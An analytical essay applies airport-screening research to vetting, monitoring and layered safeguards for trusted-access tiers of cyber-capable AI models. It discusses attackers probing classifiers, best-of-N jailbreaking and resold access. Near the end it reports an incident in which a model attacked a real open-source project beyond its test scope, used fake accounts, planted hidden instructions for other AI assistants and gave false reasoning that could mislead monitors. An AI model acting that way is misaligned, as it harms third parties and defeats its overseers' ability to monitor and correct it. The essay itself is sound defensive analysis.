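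"Carnival Booth" argues that a terrorist group could defeat airline passenger screening by sending members on harmless flights to learn who is flagged, then using the unflagged members for the attack. The paper assumes that the group has varied members, money and patience, that the screening profile seldom changes, and that police will not arrest an unarmed passenger who has done nothing. It cites a Newsweek report that the September 11 hijackers had rehearsed on the flights they later attacked. But prescreening still selected at least nine of the nineteen hijackers on September 11. Either they did not use the rehearsals to pick unflagged men, or the rehearsals were a poor guide to who would be flagged.

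### When probing discourages an attacker

An attacker who learns that the system has flagged him may give up. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, built a model that includes this possibility. It uses six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **C** | The chance that the system rates a real terrorist as high-risk |
| **r** | The share of passengers rated low-risk who get a closer search at random |
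| **p₁** | The chance that ordinary screening finds the weapons |
| **p₂** | The chance that ordinary screening plus a closer search finds them |
| **n** | The number of people who could take part in the plot |
| **T** | The lowest chance of success at which the group will still attack |

A terrorist who attacks without probing succeeds with probability:

**(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + (C + (1 − C)r)(1 − p₂)**

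The first part covers terrorists who get only ordinary screening, and the second covers those who get the closer search because of the profile or by chance.

In one example, a lone terrorist knows that C is 60%, p₁ is 20%, p₂ is 85% and T is 25%. For simplicity, r is zero. Without probing, his chance of success is 60% × 15% + 40% × 80% = 41%. This is above his threshold, T, so he attacks.

If he takes a test flight first, the system has a 60% chance of flagging him. He then knows that an attack would succeed only 15% of the time, which is below his threshold, so he abandons it. If he isn't flagged, which has a 40% chance, he attacks with an 80% chance of success. Overall, he succeeds 40% × 80% = 32% of the time. If he had attacked without knowing his rating, he would also have succeeded in the 60% × 15% = 9% of cases where he was flagged but not stopped. Probing therefore lowers his overall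 chance of success from 41% to 32%.

This result depends on deterrence. If the same man were willing to attack at a 15% chance of success, he would succeed 41% of the time whether he probed or not. The result also depends on his acting alone. If two people could carry out the attack and the system rated them independently, there would be a 64% chance that at least one went unflagged, and the group would succeed 51% of the time. A group of five would succeed 74% of the time.

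Martonosi and Barnett write that similar examples exist for groups. They object to the assumption that ratings are independent, because it implies that the intelligence services cannot see connections between dangerous people. If flagging one member leads officers to the others, a larger group gains much less from probing. The disagreement with Chakrabarti and Strauss is about how easily attackers are discouraged and how many unconnected people they can send.

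### Which argument fits AI access

A company has to tell applicants whether it has admitted them to a trusted tier, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Passing also gives an attacker more than it gives a terrorist testing airport security. The terrorist learns something from completing a test flight but must still return with a weapon, while the attacker already has access and keeps it until the company withdraws it.

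Rejection is also a weak deterrent. Martonosi and Barnett's terrorist stays away because a failed attack could end in arrest. A rejected applicant loses only some time and perhaps a fee, and can still use the default service or another company's model. In their terms, T is close to zero for many attackers. After a refusal, they may stop seeking access to the tier but still go ahead with the attack.

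Carnival Booth therefore fits vetting better, at least for groups with several identities. If seven attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is the same whether one attacker applies seven times or seven members of a group apply once each. In the earlier example, it was 52%. Martonosi and Barnett's argument fits a lone attacker who applies under a real name, since each attempt gives the company a photo document and a refusal may look like a sign that someone is suspicious.

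Their point about connected members suggests that a company can look for applications that share a payment method, a device, a referee or a block of text, and review them together, even if it cannot raise its chance of rejecting any one impostor. If it accepts or rejects all seven applications together, the attacker's chance of getting in falls back to 10%, the same as for a single attempt. Honest colleagues may also share these details, so a link should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic refusal.

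For the same reason, the company's records of past applications matter more than how long applicants must wait to reapply. A seven-day wait still allows about fifty attempts a year. Reviewers who can see the previous applications will notice if the applicant's stated history, team or purpose has changed since the last refusal.

OpenAI once had a stricter rule, which it has since relaxed. A support reply in the community forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* says that verification allowed no retries or appeals and that staff could not give reasons. The applicant answered that the page had told him to try again, and that he had done so four or five times with the same result. He believed he had found a bug. The rule had not prevented him from retrying, and without a reason he could not tell whether the system had malfunctioned or he had been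 refused.

Attackers can also probe request classifiers, and much faster, because they see a block as soon as they send a request. But this is riskier for the attacker than a test flight, because a user who keeps rewording blocked requests leaves a record, whereas an unarmed passenger looks like any other. If repeated blocks put the account at risk, some users will stop, as Martonosi and Barnett would expect, particularly those whose trusted accounts were hard to obtain.

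### What each countermeasure stops

| Countermeasure | Attacker who passes vetting | Stolen account or key | Holder who misuses or sells access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware passkey** | No effect | Strong protection | No effect |
| **Short-lived credentials and approved network addresses** | No effect | Limit how long and from where a thief can use them | Little effect |
| **Seat limits** | Limit the size of a front company's team | Fewer accounts to steal | Fewer insiders, but no protection against proxies |
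| **Ban on resale** | No effect | No effect | Deters firms with something to lose |
| **Random review** | Useful if reviewers can recognise misuse | Useful if reviewers can recognise misuse | Useful if reviewers can recognise misuse |

**Hardware passkeys.** OpenAI requires individual members of Daybreak to register two secure sign-in methods, at least one of them a passkey on a physical key. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Nobody can copy the hardware passkey to another device, and OpenAI checks the key's model using signed information from the key. Hardware passkeys protect well against phishing because the member has no reusable secret to give away.

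The recovery process matters as much as the key, since a thief may find it easier to impersonate a member who has lost a key. OpenAI makes anyone who uses a recovery key wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner some time to notice. Support staff cannot reset a password or add a sign-in method, so a thief cannot get in by persuading them to do so. As a result, an honest member who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good.

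A passkey does not help if its holder cooperates with the attackers. The Discord group reportedly used the credentials of one of its own members, who could have signed in for the others. A passkey also does little against someone who controls a computer on which the holder is already signed in.

**Short-lived credentials.** An API key works for anyone who has it. Under Anthropic's seven-day limit, a key stolen at a random moment remains valid for three and a half days on average, which is long enough to develop an exploit. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with workload identity federation, which issues software a temporary credential with limited permissions when it needs one, so there is no permanent key to leak (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*). OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved network addresses, so a thief must also get inside the organisation's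 network, but this doesn't stop an insider who already has access to that network.

**Seat limits.** Suppose each user has an independent 0.1% chance a year of losing an account to a thief or misusing it. An organisation with 25 users then has a 2.5% chance of at least one such case a year. With 75 users the chance is 7%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. Anthropic's caps on users per organisation therefore reduce the risk substantially in the two higher tiers. Defense Access, the tier with the lightest vetting, has no default cap and so allows the most accounts, although each one gives less access.

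A cap limits the number of accounts, but hundreds of outsiders can use one account if its holder runs a proxy. The company therefore also needs to watch for accounts that do more work, or more varied work, than one person plausibly could. Anthropic advises an organisation's administrators to treat the relaxed safeguards like any other privileged access and to reserve Specialized Access for the few people whose work the middle tier still blocks.

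Both companies prohibit approved customers from passing on access without permission, and Anthropic can remove those who do. A reputable testing firm has good reason to obey, because it would otherwise lose a tool that its competitors have, but a front company set up to sell access is not deterred. The ban therefore helps mainly by letting the AI company act quickly once it finds a seller, without having to prove that a buyer caused harm.

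The company could find sellers by buying access itself and tracing the account that supplies it, much as the CISPA researchers tested services from the outside. It would have to check which model it was getting, since a reseller may advertise a restricted model but supply a cheaper one.

**Random review.** Attackers cannot learn to avoid a check that picks accounts at random, which is the lesson of Carnival Booth. Jackson and colleagues suggested that randomly varying residual screening might allow its minimum level to be lower. If a company reviewed 5% of trusted accounts each month, an account misused for six months would have a 26% chance of being selected. If reviewers recognised the misuse only half the time, the chance of catching it would be 14%.

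The monthly chance of random review is low for a single account but higher for a network. If a seller had 20 accounts, reviewers would have a 64% chance of examining at least one each month. If they could trace the rest from it, random review would seriously threaten organised resale. Otherwise, the seller would lose one account and replace it.

Both airport papers favour spending more on the check that everyone passes through. In the Carnival Booth example, raising the catch rate of ordinary screening from 25% to 40% lifts the overall rate under random selection from 29% to 42.8%. That gain of 13.8 points is far larger than the three-point difference between the two methods of selection. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, when r is small, the chance of stopping an attacker is roughly p₁ + C × (p₂ − p₁). With the numbers from their example, improving both ordinary screening and the closer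 search by one percentage point stops one more attacker in a hundred, while improving the profile by one point stops only 0.65 more. For a trusted tier, the equivalent is the set of blocks and monitoring that still applies after approval, which works on stolen and resold accounts as well as on impostors.

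## Checks that continue after admission

Even with accurate vetting, some accounts in a trusted tier will be stolen and some holders will later misuse their access. Nobody can identify these accounts at admission, so the company has to keep checking every approved user for as long as they have access.

### Baseline checks compared with better flagging

Martonosi and Barnett's airport model allows a comparison between these baseline checks and better targeting. As before, p₁ is the detection rate of ordinary screening, C the chance that the profile flags an attacker and r the rate of random selection. If e is the extra detection that a closer search adds (p₂ − p₁), the chance Q of stopping an attacker who tries is:

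**Q = p₁ + [C + (1 − C) × r] × e**

If random selection is rare, r is close to zero and the formula shortens to:

**Q ≈ p₁ + C × e**

In their example, p₁ is 20%, C is 60% and e is 65%, so Q is 59%. The next table raises one number at a time by ten percentage points.

| Improvement | New Q | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline detection (p₁)** from 20% to 30% | 69% | 10 |
| **Flagging (C)** from 60% to 70% | 65.5% | 6.5 |
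| **Extra detection from the closer search (e)** from 65% to 75% | 65% | 6 |

Everyone goes through the baseline check, so any improvement to it applies to every attacker. Better flagging helps only to the extent that the closer search detects more than the baseline check, and a better closer search helps only with the 60% of attackers who are flagged.

The ten-point gain requires the closer search to improve too, from 85% to 95%, so that e stays at 65% while p₁ rises. Martonosi and Barnett think this will often happen, because the closer search includes the ordinary one. But if the new baseline check finds only weapons that the closer search would have found anyway, p₂ stays at 85%, e falls to 55%, and Q rises by only four points, to 63%, a smaller gain than either alternative gives. A baseline check is therefore worth most when it catches things a closer review would miss. Improving the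 baseline check may also cost more than improving the profile, and Martonosi and Barnett stress that nobody knows the real values.

Random checks add little to Q at low rates. In this example, searching 5% of unflagged passengers at random adds 1.3 points, and adding ten points would take a rate of about 38%. Random checks are still useful against probing. The TSA uses random and unpredictable measures throughout the airport and does not guarantee PreCheck members lighter screening on any particular trip. RAND's model also kept at least a quarter of normal screening for trusted travellers.

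For a trusted tier, p₁ is the share of attackers with approved accounts who are stopped by the remaining blocks. C is the chance that monitoring flags such an account, and e is what a human reviewer adds after a flag. Software can monitor every session, so random selection is mainly useful for choosing what reviewers read besides flagged accounts.

### Blocks and switches

Some blocks should stay in place no matter what access a user is granted. Anthropic's tiers relax only its cybersecurity safeguards, so Anthropic still applies its biology safeguards to a red team with the highest access. Someone who steals that team's account gets no extra help with pathogens. OpenAI's cyber abuse policy covers dual-use work done without permission or beyond the permission given.

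A ban works as a baseline check only if software can enforce it. A classifier can recognise an attempt to flood a website with traffic or wipe thousands of disks, but it can't distinguish an authorised break-in from an unauthorised one on the same server. Permanent blocks therefore suit activities with almost no legitimate use on live systems, while other activities have to be monitored.

Administrators usually choose which projects or roles get the weaker safeguards, and Anthropic advises them to give employees outside security-related work no access. Restricting access this way leaves fewer accounts to steal and makes monitoring easier. Twenty exploit requests are hard to notice among a thousand routine coding requests, but they stand out in a project created for malware analysis.

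### Logging and human review

Misuse is often hard to detect from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until one version gets past the safeguards. Spying and extortion campaigns may also be detectable only across many requests.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept business customers' prompts to its Mythos and Fable models, and the models' outputs, for 30 days. Automated systems search this data for misuse. Employees normally cannot read it, but a small group of approved reviewers can open anything the systems flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

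Thirty days of records is enough to spot repeated jailbreaks but not to investigate an intrusion that the victim discovers months later. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real third party's system during a cybersecurity test in January (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It found the case in stored transcripts that an earlier search had missed, and would probably never have known if it had deleted unflagged test records after 30 days. A company that cannot keep customers' full records for months could keep a summary of each account's activity, listing the type of work and the number of systems involved.

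Human review takes a lot of time because most flags are false. The earlier example had 89,960 approved accounts, of which 32 were compromised after a year. Suppose monitoring flags 60% of the compromised accounts and 1% of the honest ones. Reviewers would then examine about 19 compromised accounts and 899 honest ones, so about one flag in 48 would be correct. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 460 hours.

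### Scheduled re-vetting

PreCheck relies on recurrent checks of members' criminal history, according to HSToday's *TSA PreCheck*. In a law reproduced on CustomsMobile, Congress directed the TSA to look for weaknesses in PreCheck vetting and to consider whether members need recurrent fingerprint checks.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's guidance for applicants sets a date for renewing approval. Re-vetting is useful mainly for finding changes, such as a new owner, an expired accreditation, work that no longer matches the application, or staff who have left. Repeating the original checks would achieve little, since a genuine passport will still be genuine a year later.

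Staff departures alone justify rechecking access on a schedule. If 15% of staff leave each year, a red team of 75 loses about 11 people. If their employer forgets to remove them and the AI company asks for an updated user list once a year, each keeps access for an average of six months after leaving. A quarterly list cuts that to about six weeks. Single sign-on can solve most of this problem, because closing someone's work account also closes their access to the model, but Anthropic requires single sign-on only for Specialized Access.

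The release of a stronger model is another reason to review users again. Anthropic opened its three tiers in October, and all of them now include Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Organisations approved in October can therefore have access to a model that their reviewers could not have considered. If the new model would help an attacker much more than earlier models, the old standard for approval may be too low. The company could then re-vet users in the higher tiers first and let everyone else keep the older models in the meantime.

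### Narrowing or withdrawing access

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. It needs this discretion because an attacker can do serious damage while a company debates procedure. But in the example above, automatic withdrawal after every flag would remove 47 honest users for each compromised account. Even with a two-day suspension, honest users would lose about 1,800 days of access in total, and some might lose it while responding to an attack.

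A company can limit these losses by writing down its responses in advance:

| What the company finds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| **One unexplained flag** | Ask for proof that the client authorised the test, and leave access on |
| **Signs of a stolen account** | Suspend that account until its holder proves who they are |
| **A lapse in required security settings** | Suspend the affected project until it complies |
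| **Work well outside the stated purpose** | Return the user to a lower tier until the organisation explains |
| **Resale or a deliberate unauthorised attack** | Withdraw the whole organisation's access |

These responses should be stricter in higher tiers. A single flag for an attack on a power grid justifies suspension before any investigation, because the company cannot undo the damage.

### Client secrets and zero data retention

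A penetration tester's session may contain a client's passwords, a map of its network and flaws it has not yet fixed. If the AI company stores the session, this information could also be stolen from the company. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without their usual filters.

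Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many business customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. They would have to amend contracts and tell their own customers that another company holds the data. Some also work under rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. No published figure shows how many security firms avoid these models because of retention. Firms with the most sensitive clients have the most reason to do so, and their access may be particularly valuable to everyone else.

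**Zero data retention** means the company checks each request as it arrives and then discards it. Anthropic temporarily offers this to eligible organisations that use Fable for internal work. Real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement after misuse, according to its *Covered Models*. An organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can also use its trusted tier without retention for internal work.

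That last combination deserves more caution than the others, because the trusted tier relaxes the real-time blocks and the exemption removes the monitoring across sessions that was supposed to compensate. Suppose the figures from the airport example applied to a trusted tier, with Q at 59%. If checks on single requests flagged only 20% of attackers instead of 60%, Q would fall to 33%. It would probably fall further, because a reviewer would have no stored session to read.

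**Customer-held storage** is meant to avoid this loss. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September 2026, let customers keep records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for cyberattacks and stolen credentials, among other things, and send any flags to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must then staff the alert queue.

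An honest customer may handle flags better than Anthropic would, because the customer's staff know which tests a client has authorised and can quickly clear false alarms and recognise a stolen account. But if the customer is a front company, the flags go to the attacker. They then stop nothing and help the attacker probe the monitoring by revealing which activity it noticed. In the formula, e stays at 65% for a stolen account at an honest firm, but for the front company e drops to zero and Q drops to 20%. Anthropic's announcement does not say what happens when a customer ignores a flag.

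OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, gives the AI company slightly more information. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and report the category and severity of any alert to OpenAI. OpenAI can restrict the account on that basis, but its staff see the content only if the customer chooses to share it. A front company therefore cannot hide an alert, but it can invent an innocent explanation and share only the records that support it. OpenAI requires this system for any project that uses GPT-6 Cyber, its newest security model, with zero data retention, so it allows no exemption from cross-session monitoring on that model.

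| Arrangement | Looks for patterns across sessions | Who can read flagged content | What oversight loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's standard retention** | Yes | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Little for 30 days, then most unflagged records |
| **Anthropic's zero-retention exemption** | No | Nobody, because Anthropic stores nothing | Slow or scattered attacks, and evidence for later inquiries |
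| **Anthropic's customer-held storage with automated review** | Yes | The customer | An independent reader |
| **OpenAI's Private Safety Processing** | Yes | The customer, unless it shares the content | A way to check the customer's explanation |

Commercial pressure favours the more private options. OpenAI previewed its system in August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic announced its alternative within two weeks.

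Customer-held storage is a sensible compromise for defensive work by well-known firms. For exploit development, the AI company should at least receive the alerts and set a deadline for answering them. It could also require customers to keep sealed records for a year and open them to an outside auditor if a serious alert goes unexplained. That would preserve evidence longer than Anthropic's standard 30 days without giving the AI company a copy of every client's secrets.

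### What vetting people cannot cover

All these checks look for a dishonest or careless user, but the model can also cause harm when the user is honest. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and, as a trusted tester, had switched off the cyber classifiers.

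Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project unrelated to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no real-world harm. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

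The researchers then replayed the attack in a simulation, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued to attack in every sample, even with 16 such additions. When asked separately, it usually said that an attack would cause real harm. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. That instruction was in a summary of the model's earlier work, whereas a user would more often put such a limit in the original task. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people.

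Vetting would have rightly approved the institute, because its identity, competence and purpose were all genuine. The test's failure rate cannot be applied to approved customers, because the test was more permissive than a trusted tier, which keeps some blocks, and faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible to complete within its scope. But a red team may also give a model a long, difficult task with weakened safeguards and an internet connection.

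The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the institute's general security systems did not raise an alarm until 28 July, when they detected data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm.

Monitoring that relies on the model's own account of its work may also fail. Mythos 5's reasoning often justified the attack with the false claim that its targets were part of the simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can make misconduct harder for monitors to catch. Checking which systems the model contacts is safer. A connection to a server the client has not approved is a warning sign, whatever the model's explanation.

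The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For autonomous offensive work, an AI company could require more than attested network controls by making approval depend on a technical limit that lets the model reach only authorised targets. This limit would also restrict anyone who stole the account.

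## Whether layered screening works

An attacker who gets into a trusted tier still has to get past the remaining blocks, the monitoring and the human reviewers. Companies and airports both hope that one layer will catch what another misses. According to PBS NewsHour's *Airline Safety* (2009), the TSA told government auditors that each of its layers can stop an attack and that in combination "their security value is multiplied". But multiplying is correct only if the layers fail independently, and they often don't.

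### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a scheme has three layers and each stops 70% of attackers. If the layers are independent, an attacker who has beaten one is no more likely than anyone else to beat the next. The share who get through all three is:

**30% × 30% × 30% = 2.7%**

Now suppose that an attacker who beats the first layer has an 80% chance of beating each later one:

**30% × 80% × 80% = 19.2%**

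Seven times as many attackers succeed, although the first layer is as good as before.

Layered screening can let through more attackers than separate tests of each layer would suggest, even if the layers are unrelated, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose there are three layers, and 37.5% of attackers have an 80% chance of beating each one while the rest always fail. Each layer, tested alone, stops 70% of attackers. But only skilled attackers get past the first layer, so 19.2% of all attackers get through all three. A company that multiplied the three 30% pass rates would expect only 2.7% to get through.

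Layers can also share a weakness. A forged client contract may convince both the reviewer who approves an application and the reviewer who later asks about a suspicious session.

| Chance that a survivor of the first layer beats each later one | Attackers who beat all three |
|---|---|
| **10%** (later layers are good at catching what the first misses) | 0.3% |
| **30%** (independent layers) | 2.7% |
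| **60%** | 10.8% |
| **80%** | 19.2% |
| **100%** (later layers add nothing) | 30% |

Whether the layers are independent affects where a company should spend its money. If three independent layers each stop 70% of attackers, adding a fourth cuts the share who succeed from 2.7% to 0.8%, while improving the first layer to 80% only cuts it to 1.8%. If attackers who pass the first layer beat each later one 80% of the time, adding a fourth layer cuts the share from 19.2% to 15.4%, while improving the first to 80% cuts it to 12.8%, provided that the attackers who still pass it are no more skilled than before.

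Trusted tiers add a further problem, because passing the vetting weakens the next layer. Failing it does not stop an attacker either, since a rejected applicant can go on using the default service. Suppose default blocking and monitoring each stop 70% of attackers, so 9% succeed. The company then adds a tier. Vetting rejects 70% of attackers, and for approved users the blocks stop only 30%. If every attacker applies:

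- **Approved attackers who succeed:** 30% × 70% × 30% = 6.3% of all attackers
- **Rejected attackers who succeed on the default service:** 70% × 30% × 30% = 6.3% of all attackers

In total, 12.6% of attackers succeed, more than before the company added vetting. As in the earlier example, the tier lets more attackers through unless the default becomes stricter. If the people who can fool a vetting team also evade monitoring 80% of the time, 16.8% of all attackers succeed through the tier alone.

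### Stewart and Mueller's model of airport layers

The most detailed public estimate of how well airport security layers work together multiplies their probabilities as if the layers were independent. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, started from the TSA's list of 21 layers. They removed five that would not affect a passenger carrying a bomb, such as hardened cockpit doors. They added the chance that the bomb is defective and the chance that the aircraft survives the explosion as two further layers.

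There was little data on how often each layer works, so Stewart and Mueller described each layer's chance of working with a phrase, such as "probably not", and converted it to a percentage on a fixed scale (25% in that case). They took many of the rates from their own earlier studies.

| Layer | Assumed chance of stopping the attack |
|---|---|
| **Aircraft survives the explosion** | 50% |
| **Bomb is defective** | 35% |
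| **Checkpoint screening, including PreCheck** | 30% |
| **FBI, police and tip-offs** | 25% |
| **Passengers resist** | 25% |
| **Intelligence** | 15% |
| **Eight others, including dogs and the No Fly List** | 5% each |
| **Four others, including behaviour detection and air marshals** | About 1% each |

Together these layers stop 93.1% of attacks by an organised group that has already decided to go ahead. Including deterrence raises the figure to over 98%.

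The two largest contributions come from the bomb being defective and the aircraft surviving, neither of which is screening. Without them, the other sixteen layers stop about 79% of attacks, and the measures that apply before boarding stop about 69%. The 93% and 98% figures include both contributions, so an AI company that used either figure as a typical result for layered screening would overstate what screening achieves.

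A popular claim about PreCheck comes from an earlier version of the analysis, from 2016. Skift (2016) reported that standard security reduced the risk by over 98% and that PreCheck raised this to 99%. A gain of one percentage point is the top of the range. With half of passengers in PreCheck, the executive summary, which Schneier on Security reproduces, puts the gain at 0.056 of a percentage point against terrorist organisations and 0.021 against lone attackers.

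The 2018 paper credits PreCheck with an improvement of half a percentage point, before counting deterrence. It assumes that PreCheck raises the checkpoint's detection rate from 25% to 30%. The 30% figure in turn assumes that detection falls by nearly 40%, to about 15%, for passengers rated low-risk and rises by almost 30%, to about 32%, for those rated high-risk. The average can reach 30% only if roughly one attacker in seven is rated low-risk and gets the lighter screening, and no one has measured the real share. If it were more than about 43%, PreCheck would lower the checkpoint's detection rate.

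The gain also depends on what the TSA does with the time it saves. According to RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012), the agency has to use that time to screen everyone else better. But GAO found that in its 2015 budget request, the TSA expected to save $100 million from risk-based screening, mostly by cutting 1,441 full-time posts. Stewart and Mueller report that the number of screeners later fell by more than 1,500, and they count the savings as a benefit. Some of the saved effort may still have gone to the public lanes, but the part taken as staff cuts couldn't improve screening there.

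*What airline passengers want most* (Chaffee, 2017) describes another study that favours more expedited screening. A principal architect of the TSA's screening system co-wrote that study, so it is not an outside assessment.

**The objection that the rates are assumed.** A reader of Schneier's blog complained that the 2016 study assumed a high rate of effectiveness instead of measuring it. Stewart and Mueller answer this kind of objection by varying the rates, and conclude that the result is robust because the total seldom moves by more than four points. The same changes look larger as a share of the attacks that succeed:

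| Change to the model | Attacks stopped | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| **Checkpoint stops 5% instead of 30%** | 90.6% | 9.4% |
| **Checkpoint stops nothing** | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| **Airport worker hands over the bomb after the checkpoint** | 88.3% | 11.7% |
| **Every layer before boarding is half as good** | 85.6% | 14.4% |

In the model, halving the rates before boarding doubles the number of successful attacks. Published estimates for the checkpoint alone differ by far more than that. Martonosi and Barnett expected it to catch about 50%, and a former chief risk officer at the TSA put the figure at 75 to 85%, while government testers found that it "often failed". If the checkpoint caught 85%, only 1.5% of attacks in the model would succeed.

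Stewart and Mueller defend the assumption of independence by arguing that most layers do not affect one another. For example, the presence of an air marshal on board does not change how well a dog at the airport performs. They are right, but a skilled attacker may still beat both. Their own example of an insider shows how layers can fail together. In 2016 an airport employee in Somalia handed a laptop containing a bomb to a passenger who had already passed the checkpoint. The bomb went off, but the aircraft survived. In the model, the employee's act removes the checkpoint, the dogs and three other layers at once.

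### How layers interfere with one another

RAND's report argues that some layers work better together and others interfere with each other. In its example, officers look for signs of stress at a checkpoint, but nervous attackers no longer stand out if the screening itself makes everyone agitated.

Reason's *RAND Does What the TSA Won't* quotes other examples from the RAND report of how an added layer can weaken security. Screeners who have a body scanner may search less carefully because they trust the machine. A device that raises many false alarms can take staff away from other checks. More layers also need more employees, any of whom could be an insider threat. These mechanisms are plausible, but RAND presents them as possibilities, not as effects it has measured.

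*Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration* (Roth, 2015), testimony by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, describes a case in which one layer of screening overruled another. A screening officer recognised a traveller from news coverage. The traveller had belonged to a domestic terrorist group and served several years in prison, but the boarding pass showed PreCheck status, which the TSA's automated risk rules had granted without individual vetting. The officer told a supervisor, who instructed him to do nothing and let the traveller through the PreCheck lane.

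The officer noticed what the automated rules had missed, as a second layer should, but his supervisor trusted the rules. The TSA agreed to clarify when officers can send a PreCheck passenger to standard screening. Reviewers at an AI company could make the supervisor's mistake if they assume a strange session is legitimate because the customer was approved. They need authority to act on what they see, and the person who approved the customer should not be able to overrule them without a second person's agreement.

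Screening layers work well together when doubt at one leads to a closer check at the next. In the Hindawi case of 1986, Israeli security staff at Heathrow interviewed a pregnant woman whose fiancé had hidden a bomb in her luggage. Stewart and Mueller write that the interview was inconclusive, so officials searched her bags and found the bomb.

Stewart and Mueller cite a TSA administrator's estimate that Israel spends about ten times as much per passenger on security as the United States does. In their model, putting an air marshal on every flight and adding interviews that stop half of attackers raise the share of attacks stopped from 93.1% to 96.6%.

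### Behaviour detection

The TSA also trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The programme employed more than 2,800 people and cost about $878 million between 2007 and 2012, according to *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015).

The evidence that the TSA's behaviour detection worked is poor. In 2013, GAO reviewed more than 400 studies of how people detect deception and concluded that observers who rely on behavioural cues do "the same as or slightly better than chance" (quoted in Stewart and Mueller). The TSA had run its own validation study in 2011, but GAO found that the agency had not chosen the airports at random, had collected the data unevenly and had struggled to get a large enough comparison group of randomly selected passengers.

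Stewart and Mueller add that about 10 billion passengers had passed through American airports since 2001, and that behaviour detection officers appear not to have found a single terrorist about to attack a flight. This is weaker evidence against the programme than the 400 studies, because at the National Research Council's assumed rate of one bomber in six billion journeys, even a perfect detector that watched everybody would have found only one or two.

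Roth mentions two cases in which an official's suspicion did work. In 1999 a customs officer in Washington state thought a driver was behaving oddly and had his car searched. It contained explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. In 2001 an immigration officer refused entry to a man who gave evasive answers and who turned out to be the intended twentieth hijacker. The immigration officer was judging answers to questions, which gives more evidence than watching a queue. Two successes also do not show how many innocent people officers stopped or how many attackers they missed.

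The research matters most to AI companies whose reviewers interview applicants or question approved users about their work. A reviewer can test whether someone understands the malware analysis they claim to do, but judging someone's honesty by how they look on a video call is likely to be little more accurate than chance.

### Managed Inclusion

In November 2012, the TSA began sending randomly chosen passengers through its PreCheck lanes without vetting them, under a programme called Managed Inclusion. It did this when few eligible travellers were in those lanes. The layers of screening meant to keep the programme safe included behaviour detection officers, dogs or hand swabs to check for explosives, and random further searches at the metal detector.

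The TSA tested each of these layers and concluded that each was effective by itself and that together they provided more security than ordinary screening. But it had never tested them together, even though one of its offices had recommended this in January 2013. At the end of 2014, GAO reported that the TSA expected the combined testing to take 12 to 18 months but could not produce a written plan for it.

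Testing each layer separately could not reveal the scheme's most basic fault, which was that layers were sometimes missing in practice. TSA data for early 2014 showed that airports did not always meet the requirements for hand swabs. Roth told senators in 2015 that the layers meant to make up for the missing risk assessment were "often simply not present".

Screening lets many more attackers through when layers are sometimes missing. Three layers that each stop 70% of attackers let 2.7% through if all three are always present. If each layer is present only half the time, and they go missing independently, 27.5% get through. If the same staff shortage removes all three on half of all days, 51% get through. An AI company can have the same problem when one outage stops both its classifiers and its monitoring, or when a customer's exemption from data retention removes the records that reviewers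 would need.

The agency's targets also gave it a reason to expand the scheme before testing it. They called for expedited screening of 25% of passengers by the end of 2013 and 50% by the end of 2014. Because these targets counted only how many people went through the faster lanes, the agency could have met them even if detection had fallen. The replacement target, approved in November 2015, also measured volume, calling for 25 million people on the PreCheck lists.

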